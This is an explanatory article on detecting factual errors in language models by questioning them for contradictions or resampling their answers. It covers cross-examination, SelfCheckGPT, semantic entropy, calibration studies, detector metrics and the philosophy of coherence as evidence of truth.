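# Cross-examining language models for inconsistency to detect factual errors

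## Factual errors and the idea of checking a model against itself

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that sometimes contains false statements. One way to find a false statement is to question the model further about it and look for contradictory answers. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model that claimed the Greek god of marriage is Hera. A second language model asked it who the Greek god of marriage is, who the wife of Zeus is, whether Hera has anything to do with marriage, and whether other deities do. The first model answered that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and that Hera is the wife of Zeus and the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. After a further question about Hymenaeus, the second model judged the original claim incorrect, without either model consulting a reference work.

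The vocabulary comes from the courtroom, where a lawyer tries to draw out contradictory statements from a witness. A *claim* is the single factual statement whose truth is in doubt. The *examinee* is the model that made the claim and answers questions about it, and the *examiner* is the model or person that asks the questions and gives the verdict. A *contradiction* is a pair of statements that cannot both be true.

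### Why check a model without reference material

Readers can check a claim by looking it up, but often they have no convenient source, and giving the model a search engine only partly solves the problem. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* (2026) describes HalluHard, a deliberately difficult test with questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 produced false or unsupported content in about 60 percent of cases without web search and about 30 percent with it. On the research questions, search reduced references to works that do not exist from 38.6 to 7 percent. Cases in which the cited source did not support the claim fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent, which is still high enough that confirming a cited paper exists does not confirm the claim.

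Newer models do better, partly because they decline to answer more often. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall, the most accurate model answered 68 percent of the questions correctly. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 percent, and the next lowest was 11 percent. A model with a low rate mostly declines or gives a partial answer when it doesn't know the correct one, but it still makes some false claims and gives no such warning when it does.

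The style of an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy. Older and weaker language models often wrote obvious nonsense, as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) points out, but a modern model's false sentences read as well as its true ones. The start-up Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots and reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain factual errors. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) also reports that Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so this finding calls for some caution.

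Human fact checkers have found similar evidence. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers were accurate. But when asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study. (England's women won the European Championship in 2025.) Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, complained that the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

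One could also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models stated 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time. Most models were underconfident on easy tests and much too confident on hard ones. In one task, the model had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and a minimum age, then state the probability that the guess was close enough. In the hardest version, where the guess had to fall within one year, average confidence was 34.2 percent and the true probability was 9.6 percent. This pattern makes stated confidence less useful for finding errors, since most errors occur on hard questions.

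Models also differ a great deal. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly reports 25 percent each time gets 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two got 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, and five did worse than the random guesser.

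Models also tend to be more confident in an answer that appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as a message from the user. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answer, depending on how the researchers elicited confidence, and the effect did not depend on whether the answer was right.

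Stated confidence can still be useful. A model that always overstates its confidence by ten points may still give lower numbers to its false claims than to its true ones, and a detector can use that ordering. The studies do undermine reliance on a single "95 percent sure" from a model whose calibration is unknown. Questioning the model further gives the examiner more evidence, and it can work as a *black-box method*, which uses only the model's text output and needs no access to its probabilities or internal states.

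### What counts as a factual error

A *factual error* is a false claim about the world. Researchers more often use the broader term "hallucination". Alansari and Luqman distinguish factuality errors from faithfulness errors, in which the output departs from the user's instructions or from a document the user supplied. "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah" is a factual error whether or not the user supplied a document. If a user supplies a passage about plastic harming marine life and asks what harm plastic does, the answer that it disrupts recycling in cities is unfaithful to the passage, even if it is true.

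Either kind of failure can occur without the other. In another of Alansari and Luqman's examples, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The reference text does not mention the date, so the addition is unsupported, but it may well be true. Conversely, an exact summary of a mistaken newspaper article is faithful but false. Someone checking faithfulness always has the source document to compare against. The methods here check whether a claim is true, and there may be no document to compare it with.

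An answer of "I don't know" contains no claim, so it cannot be a factual error, although many tests count it as a failure. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. The rest did not exclude hesitant answers. This difference affects how detection results should be read, because a hesitant answer is much easier to flag than a confident false one.

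### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot may answer 2025 one day and 2022 another because its search results changed or the company updated the model. But its answers can vary even without such changes, because of how a language model generates text.

The model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

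p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next step, one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

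Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose the score for "C" is one point higher than for "D" and every other token has a negligible chance. At a temperature of 1, the model writes C 73 percent of the time and D 27 percent. At 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and at 2 it is 62 to 38. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called *greedy decoding*, so every answer is C.

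If D had been one point ahead, greedy decoding would have produced the same wrong answer every time, and the model would have looked consistent. *Resampling*, which means putting the same question to a model several times, is therefore informative only when random sampling is on. However, a high temperature also adds random variation to answers that were right.

After collecting several answers, the next step is to decide whether they agree in meaning, since answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" can be worded differently but mean the same thing. The usual tool is *entailment*, where sentence A entails sentence B if B must be true whenever A is. Two answers are *semantically equivalent*, meaning the same thing, if each entails the other. They contradict each other if one entails that the other is false.

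Answers can fail the test of equivalence without contradicting each other. "BSkyB's digital service launched on 1 October 1998" entails that it launched in 1998, but the second statement does not entail the first. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method put these two answers into separate groups and flagged a probable error, although the answers differed only in precision. The entailment check can also introduce mistakes because it usually relies on a language model, either a general-purpose one or a smaller one trained for the task.

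Three families of methods use such comparisons. Resampling methods ask the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. A second family changes the question or derives new ones, for instance by rewording it, reversing it or splitting the claim into parts. A new question whose answer bears on the truth of the claim is called a *verification question*. In the third family, cross-examination, an examiner chooses its questions based on earlier answers and then gives a verdict.

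### Measuring how well a detector works

All these methods produce a verdict or a score for how suspect each claim is. As an illustration, a detector could score eight claims by the share of ten resampled answers that contradict each one. The claims are real examples or familiar facts and myths, but the scores are made up.

| Claim | In fact | Suspicion score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
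| The Greek god of marriage is Hera | False | 0.9 | Reject |
| The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah | False | 0.8 | Reject |
| Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C | True | 0.7 | Reject |
| England last won a major football trophy in 2022 | False | 0.3 | Accept |
| BSkyB's digital service launched in 1998 | True | 0.2 | Accept |
| Fado is the national music of Portugal | True | 0.1 | Accept |
| Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* | True | 0.1 | Accept |
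| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | False | 0.0 | Accept |

Cohen and colleagues measure how well a detector catches false claims, and the definitions here do the same. *Precision* is the share of rejected claims that are false, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of all false claims that the detector rejects, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), here 0.57. All three depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector would also reject the football claim, and precision, recall and F1 would each be 0.75.

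The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. The table has four false claims and four true ones, which make 16 pairs. The Hera and Jeddah claims each score higher than all four true claims, the football claim scores higher than three, and the Great Wall claim scores higher than none, so the AUROC is 11/16, or 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

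A useless detector can have a high F1. One that rejected all eight claims would have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be 0.67, higher than the 0.57 above. Its AUROC would be 0.5, the correct value for a detector that does no better than chance. But AUROC doesn't account for how common false claims are. If there were five times as many true claims with the same scores, the original detector's AUROC would still be 0.69, but at the threshold of 0.5 it would reject five true claims along with the two false ones, and its precision would drop to 0.29.

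### Two opposite meanings of "confabulation"

In this invented example, the Great Wall claim gets a score of zero because the model repeats the myth every time. Questioning can expose errors that vary from answer to answer but not errors that recur, and researchers use the same word for both.

Farquhar and colleagues call a claim a *confabulation* if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their main example is the sotorasib answers. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a common misconception. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the word in roughly this way. Kim and colleagues, writing in October 2026, use it to mean nearly the reverse, a confident error that no rewording, change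 of instruction or decoding setting corrects. If any of these brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". Yarin Gal is an author of both the 2024 and the October 2026 papers, so the conflicting definitions do not come from rival groups.

The two definitions can overlap, however. If a model gives a different wrong answer every time and never the right one, its errors are arbitrary, as the 2024 definition requires, and rewording the question cannot correct them, as the 2026 definition requires.

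| Answers to the repeated or reworded question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Term used from here on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong on repetition | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Unstable error |
| Always wrong, but in different ways | Confabulation | Confabulation | Unstable error |
| Always the same wrong answer | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Persistent error |

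An *unstable error* is a false answer that changes when the question is repeated or reworded, and a *persistent error* is a false answer that stays the same. Which term applies depends on what the examiner has tried. Kim and colleagues note that adding more phrasings can turn what they call a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a correct answer still counts once it has been observed. Similarly, an error that persists through ten rewordings may change on the eleventh.

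## What a contradiction proves and what agreement suggests

If an examiner questions a model about a claim and two of its answers contradict each other, at least one of them must be false, however the model produced them. If the answers agree, the claim is more likely to be true, but this inference is statistical. It depends on what kinds of mistakes the model makes, and it can fail.

### What a contradiction leaves open

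Cohen and colleagues quote a line from the 1957 courtroom film *Witness for the Prosecution*: "Were you lying then or are you lying now?" A lawyer who can ask this has shown that at least one of the witness's statements is false, but not which one.

When a model's answers contradict each other, the most common one can still be wrong. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Given three differently worded sentences about who makes the Nissan Livina Geniss, a car, BERT answered "Renault" twice and "Nissan", the correct answer, only once. Contradictory answers can also all be wrong. BERT gave Microsoft, Google and Sony as the maker of iCloud, which Apple makes.

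When a model contradicts itself, the claim being checked may be the true one. In one of Cohen and colleagues' transcripts, GPT-3 correctly claimed that the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When asked which club he joined that year, it answered Sporting CP, the club he left. The examiner, a second copy of GPT-3, rejected the original claim. The examiner also rejected GPT-3's correct claim that the Statue of Freedom stands on top of the US Capitol, after GPT-3 called the figure the Statue of Liberty in a later answer.

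To conclude from a contradiction that a claim is false, the examiner therefore has to assume that true claims rarely lead to mistaken side answers. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of their cross-examinations and found false side answers in about 14 percent of the cases where the claim was true, and in about half of the cases where the claim was false and the examiner detected the error. This difference supports the assumption, but the percentages do not estimate how often side answers are wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose 48 examinations with a right verdict and 48 with a wrong one.

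### What agreement takes for granted

The inference from "no contradiction found" to "the claim is true" needs four premises:

- False claims fit badly with the model's other answers.
- The examiner's questions reach the places where they fit badly.
- The model does not simply copy its answers from the claim.
- The examiner recognises a contradiction when there is one.

A false claim often fits badly with a model's other answers. ChatGPT claimed that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard, but when questioned it answered that most emperors were clean-shaven and that Augustus encouraged his advisers to shave. It had learned enough about Augustus to undermine the claim. Myths are harder to detect this way. People who repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon may add that astronauts saw it, and a model trained on their writing can learn the supporting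 story along with the myth. Cohen and colleagues suspect that something like this explains many of their method's failures. In about 80 percent of the examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given false answers to the examiner's questions, and they suggest that it had learned a large set of wrong facts that are "mutually consistent".

A myth usually conflicts with some other fact. For example, a model that claims the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon may repeat the supporting story if an examiner asks what astronauts saw. But if the examiner asks how wide the wall is and how far away the Moon is, the answers, a few metres and about 384,000 kilometres, make the claim absurd. Formal rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one, can suggest some useful questions. But nobody can ask every useful question,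 so finding no contradiction means only that the questions asked didn't reveal one.

Copying is a risk in Cohen and colleagues' method because the examinee's prompt for each new question includes its own claim and its earlier answers. A language model continues the text in its prompt, so a claim there can make matching answers more likely. In the Ronaldo transcript, for example, the examiner asked for proof that Ronaldo had joined Sporting CP in 2003, and GPT-3 replied that the club had released official documents confirming the transfer, which never happened. The examiner then had two answers against the true claim, but the second only elaborated on the first.

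The examiner can also miss a contradiction within the answers it receives. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (corners), when it has six, and the examiner, another copy of ChatGPT, accepted the claim. Under questioning, ChatGPT had answered that an octahedron has eight triangular faces, 12 edges, and eight vertices where three edges meet. These numbers pass some simple checks. Eight vertices with three edges each give 12 edges, because each edge joins two vertices, and eight triangles also give 12, because each edge is shared by two faces. But any convex solid with flat faces obeys Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. Here the sum is 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, so the answers cannot all be right. ChatGPT even placed some of the vertices at the centres of the faces.

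This case weakens Cohen and colleagues' explanation a little. The false side answers in their failed examinations may sometimes have been inconsistent in ways the examiner didn't notice.

Examiners also make the opposite mistake. ChatGPT said that the Irish songwriter Ben Findon wrote "I'm in the Mood for Dancing", a claim that Cohen and colleagues count as true. The examiner rejected it because ChatGPT later listed Findon as one of three writers, but someone can say that Findon wrote the song without denying that he had co-writers. ChatGPT had also called him British, which is hard to reconcile with "Irish", but the examiner did not mention this in its verdict. Some questions have several right answers. Elazar and colleagues note that a model can name both Albania and Bulgaria as neighbours of Greece without contradicting itself, so they measured consistency only for relations with a single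 right answer.

### Uncertainty, wording and conflicting beliefs

Answers can disagree for different reasons, and an examiner can often tell the reasons apart by repeating each question several times.

If a model gives different answers to an identically worded question, as with the two targets for the cancer drug sotorasib, the model is uncertain and there is reason to doubt its first answer.

Sometimes a model gives a stable answer to each wording of a question, but the answers differ between wordings. Elazar and colleagues always took BERT's top-ranked answer, so random sampling did not affect their results. BERT still completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, which is correct, and "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar. BERT can produce the right answer here, but the disagreement shows that its answer depends on the wording.

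Finally, a model may have conflicting beliefs, where "belief" is shorthand for an answer that it gives reliably. Its answers to two different questions are each stable, but they cannot both be true. ChatGPT's numbers for the octahedron would be an example if it gave them every time. Repeating either question would then not expose the error, and only comparing the two answers could.

A model's answers can depend heavily on how a question is presented even when its overall score barely changes. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave multiple-choice tests to 16 older open models. On Med-HALT, a medical test, they shuffled the order of the answer options. Llama2-13B-Chat got about 35 percent right whatever the order, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, yet its answer changed at least once on about 60 percent of the questions. They argue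 that the harm is the same whether a model is guessing or has learned a fact that is hard to elicit, because the user receives conflicting answers either way. That seems right for the user, but the distinction still matters to an examiner, because a better question can bring out a fact the model has learned but cannot improve a guess.

### How far agreement between paraphrases tracks truth

Elazar and colleagues also measured how closely consistency correlates with accuracy. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ..." express the same relation. *Consistency* is the percentage of pairs of patterns for the same relation to which the model gives the same answer. The most consistent model, BERT-large, reached only 61.1 percent, even though choosing from a list of plausible answers made the task easier.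 Consistency ranged from 92 percent for capital cities to 44 percent for ownership.

Agreement was weak evidence of truth. BERT-large's answers agreed in 65.2 percent of pairs for facts it got right under at least one wording and in 48.1 percent for facts it never got right, so agreement was only about 1.4 times as common when the model could produce the fact. For the facts it never got right, all the matching answers were wrong. For example, it named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three wordings, even though the correct answer, Yahoo, was in the question.

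Perfect consistency requires no knowledge of the subject. Elazar and colleagues tested a trivial program that always gives the most common answer for a relation, so it names the same city as everyone's birthplace. It was 100 percent consistent and 23.1 percent accurate. When they trained a smaller version of BERT only to give the same answer to every paraphrase, its consistency rose from 58.2 to 80.8 percent and its accuracy fell from 45.6 to 16.9 percent. When they combined this with ordinary training on the sentences, consistency rose only to 64.0 percent, but accuracy improved slightly, to 47.4 percent.

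These models are far weaker than current chatbots, so the percentages do not apply to chatbots. The training result still suggests that a developer who rewards a model for agreeing with itself could make its errors harder to detect. The effect of more training data also varies. Elazar and colleagues tested versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and found that one trained on a million tokens was less accurate but more consistent than one trained on a hundred million. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) tested the same series of models on reasoning tasks and found that accuracy and consistency rose together as the training data grew.

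### Coherence as evidence of truth

Philosophers have argued for decades about when agreement is evidence of truth. *Coherentism* is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. An old objection is that an invented story can fit together perfectly. Olsson (2002) writes in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a good novel may be more coherent than reality.

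The usual reply draws on the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable. A false witness could tell any of many stories, so several are unlikely to choose the same one by chance. Lewis required the witnesses to be independent and each report to be some evidence on its own.

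*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* gives an example in which ten suspects, one of them named Smith, are equally likely to have committed a crime. Suppose each witness names the real criminal 30 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. (These reliability figures are invented.) The table shows the probability that Smith did it after one, two or three witnesses have named him.

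| Witnesses naming Smith | Independent, right 30% of the time | Independent, guessing at random | Later witnesses copy the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 62% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 86% | 10% | 30% |

Laurence BonJour, a leading coherentist, claimed in 1985 that Lewis had asked for too much, and that independent witnesses could establish a story even if no single report had any credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains why this fails on the standard definition of independence. Let A be the statement that Smith did it, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that he did. The reports are independent if, once we know whether A is true, one report says nothing further about the other. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds of A:

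P(A | E₁, E₂) / P(¬A | E₁, E₂) = [P(A) / P(¬A)] × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | ¬A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | ¬A)]

If a single report leaves the probability of A unchanged, its ratio is 1, and multiplying by 1 any number of times changes nothing. Michael Huemer gave the first version of this argument and later rejected the definition of independence it relies on, but that definition remains standard.

Repeated answers from one language model meet this condition poorly. They are independent given the model's probabilities, but the theorem requires them to be independent given the truth. Suppose that the Great Wall claim is false and that the examiner does not know whether the model has learned the myth. One "yes" makes it much more likely that the model has learned it, and so makes another "yes" more likely. Ten such answers are more like interviewing one witness ten times than interviewing ten witnesses.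 Olsson notes that partial dependence weakens the effect of agreement without removing it, so reworded questions may still help if they draw on different things the model has learned.

Lewis's argument also explains why some agreement is stronger evidence of accuracy. If a model repeatedly gives the same exact date for an obscure event, that is stronger evidence than repeatedly giving the same answer to a yes/no question, where there is only one possible wrong answer. But this assumes that wrong answers vary, which isn't true when a popular misconception leads the model to repeat the same one.

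Bovens and Hartmann, in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a reason to doubt that any score for how well a set of answers fits together can be converted into a probability of truth in general, even with independent and partially reliable sources. Their proof compares two sets of three statements. The first set is more likely to be true when source reliability is low, and the second is more likely when it is high. No ranking by coherence alone can be right in both cases, so an examiner also needs to know how reliable the examinee is. Coherence can still be useful evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations in which, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one.

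### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 percent of a model's claims are false, and that the examiner finds a contradiction for 70 percent of the false claims and 10 percent of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 300 are false and 700 are true. The examiner finds contradictions for 210 false claims and 70 true ones, so a contradiction raises the chance that a claim is false from 30 percent to 75 percent (210/280). Of the 720 claims without a contradiction, 90 are false, so finding none lowers the chance to 12.5 percent.

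Now take a better model, with only 10 percent of its claims false, and suppose that three quarters of its errors are persistent. The examiner finds contradictions for 90 percent of the unstable errors but only 10 percent of the persistent ones, and still for 10 percent of the true claims. For 10,000 claims this gives:

| | Contradiction found | None found | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True claims | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
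| Unstable errors | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Persistent errors | 75 | 675 | 750 |
| All claims | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

When the examiner finds no contradiction, the chance of error is 700/8,800, or about 8 percent, only slightly below the initial 10 percent. When it finds one, the chance is 300/1,200, or 25 percent, so three out of four rejected claims are true.

Part of this change comes from errors being rarer. If the examiner still caught 70 percent of them, a contradiction would mean a 44 percent chance of error, already down from the earlier 75 percent. But the absence of a contradiction would lower the chance to 3.6 percent, and persistent errors account for the difference between that and 8 percent.

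The share of errors that are persistent in practice depends heavily on the subject. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors were persistent on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but they found many more unstable ones on Med-HALT. In the invented example, asking the same question more often would help very little if it only exposed more unstable errors. Even if the examiner caught all 250 of them, the chance that an answer is wrong when no contradiction appears would still be 7.7 percent. Catching half of the persistent errors instead of a tenth, with everything else as in the table, would lower that chance to 4.7 percent.

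## Asking the same question many times

Resampling is the simplest way to look for unstable errors, though it does not help with persistent ones. It requires no new questions, and the examinee answers each time from the original prompt alone, so it cannot copy its earlier claim.

Two methods from 2023 turn a set of resampled answers into a score. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of a longer text, and semantic entropy scores a question.

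### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks a response, such as a short biography, that a model generated at temperature 0. The researchers give the model the same prompt another 20 times at temperature 1. They then use software to compare each sentence of the original response with each new passage and score it, in most versions from 0 (consistent) to 1 (inconsistent). They expect a model that has learned a lot about a person to keep producing the same facts, and one that has learned little to make up different details each time.

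They tried five ways of measuring agreement:

- The BERTScore version represents words as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning in context. It finds the most similar sentence in each new passage, averages these similarities and subtracts the average from 1.
- The question-answering version uses one program to write multiple-choice questions about the sentence and another to answer them, first from the original response and then from each new passage. In its basic form, the score is the share of new passages that lead to a different answer.
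- The n-gram version counts how often each word, or short run of words, occurs in all the passages together. With single words, the sentence's score is −log p for its rarest word, where p is that word's estimated probability. A date that appears in only one passage produces a high score.
- The NLI (natural language inference) version uses a small language model trained to recognise entailment and contradiction. The score is the average probability that the new passages contradict the sentence.
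- The prompt version asks a large language model whether each new passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average.

Unlike some of the others, the prompt version measures lack of support rather than contradiction. Suppose a biography includes the sentence "She studied law at Leeds". Of 20 new passages, four repeat this, six name a different subject or university, and ten don't mention her education. Only six contradict the sentence, but because the prompt is about support, the judging model should answer "no" for the other ten as well, which gives a score of 16/20, or 0.8. A true but minor detail can therefore look suspect just because it rarely appears in the new passages.

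The NLI model has a third option, "neutral", for passages that neither entail nor contradict the sentence, but Manakul and colleagues leave it out. If z_e and z_c are the model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction, they use

P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

A passage that doesn't mention Leeds still contributes a number between 0 and 1, which depends on which of the two options the NLI model happens to score higher.

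### The test on GPT-3 biographies

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on a version of GPT-3 that was among the strongest models when they built their dataset. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people, chosen from the longer entries in a collection of Wikipedia biographies to avoid very obscure ones. Human annotators labelled 516 of the 1,908 sentences (27 percent) accurate, 631 (33 percent) partly inaccurate and 761 (40 percent) entirely made up. In 32 of the passages, GPT-3 had made up everything.

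Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences. Where they disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.60 for the three labels and 0.75 for the choice between accurate and inaccurate.

The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 73 on the task of finding all inaccurate sentences, because 73 percent of the sentences were inaccurate. In a harder task, the detector had to find the entirely made-up sentences in the 206 passages that were not entirely made up. The last column shows how closely each method's average score for a passage correlated with the human labels.

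| Method | All inaccurate sentences | Harder task | Correlation for whole passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-3's probabilities, average over the sentence | 83.2 | 38.9 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3's probabilities, least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, single-word counts | 85.6 | 41.0 | 0.65 |
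| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 0.78 |

The prompt version did best on every measure. Three of the other versions were worse at finding inaccurate sentences than a method that uses the probability of the least likely token. That method requires no extra samples, but many companies do not give users access to token probabilities.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 new passages with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. For the prompt version, this raised the score for finding all inaccurate sentences only from 93.4 to 93.6, but raised the score on the harder task, picking out complete inventions from a mixture of true, partly true and false sentences, from 53.2 to 65.3. GPT-3's own samples were nearly as good as a reference text for the first task, but much worse for the second.

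These scores come from tests on a model that got nearly three quarters of its sentences at least partly wrong. Current chatbots make far fewer errors, so a detector would have to find them among many more true sentences. Scoring by sentence is also coarse, because a sentence can contain both true and false information.

The prompt version requires many model calls. The passages averaged eight sentences, so comparing each sentence with 20 new passages takes 160 calls to the judging model, on top of the 20 calls that produce the passages. Using only four new passages would cut the judging calls to 32, and it lowered the correlation with human labels only from 0.78 to 0.76. The NLI version is nearly as accurate and uses a much smaller model for the comparisons.

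### Semantic entropy

When a question has a short answer, an examiner can compare whole answers instead of individual sentences. *Entropy* measures how widely probability spreads over a set of possibilities. It is zero if one possibility is certain and highest if all are equally likely. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the entropy of a model's exact wording is misleading, and propose measuring the entropy of the meanings of its answers.

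For example, suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Combining the two answers that mean Paris reduces the entropy to 0.33.

The method has three steps. The software draws several answers to the question, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups:

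H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all the groups.

To form the groups, the software puts the first answer in a group of its own. It compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, and adds it to a group if the two answers entail each other. If no group fits, the answer starts a new one. The software includes the question in each comparison, because "Paris" entails something only as an answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

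Kuhn and colleagues calculate p(c) from the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. Farquhar and colleagues added a "discrete" version that simply uses the share of sampled answers in each group, which makes it a black-box method. They found that it worked about as well. With ten samples, it gives the following results:

| Ten answers, by group | Calculation | H | e^H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
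| 10 | −1 ln 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | −(2 × 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1) | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| 1 in each of ten groups | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 | 10.0 |

The last column is easier to interpret because e^H is the number of equally common meanings that would give the same entropy. A split of 7, 2 and 1 is about as uncertain as an even split between slightly more than two meanings.

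A high entropy indicates that the model is unsure about the question, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the 7–2–1 case, H is 0.80 whether the claim under examination belongs to the group of seven or is the single odd answer. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains two examples of this problem from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Asked where in the body the sphenoid bone is, Llama 2 gave the wrong main answer, "brain". Of the eight sampled answers listed, four were "skull", which is correct, two were "head" and two were "brain". Asked what became an official language of Canada in September 1969, it correctly answered "French", and the nine listed samples were "French" five times, "Quebec" three times and "constitution" once. If every distinct answer forms its own group, the entropy is 1.04 for the wrong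 answer and 0.94 for the right one, so no sensible threshold would separate them.

### How well semantic entropy finds wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues first tested the method on four models from the open OPT family, the largest with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest model's ten sampled answers had an average of 1.9 different meanings when its main answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the different meanings reached 0.79, so most of the signal came from grouping answers by meaning, and the entropy formula added a little. The formula mattered more on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a paragraph it is given. There, semantic entropy reached 0.77 and counting reached 0.66.

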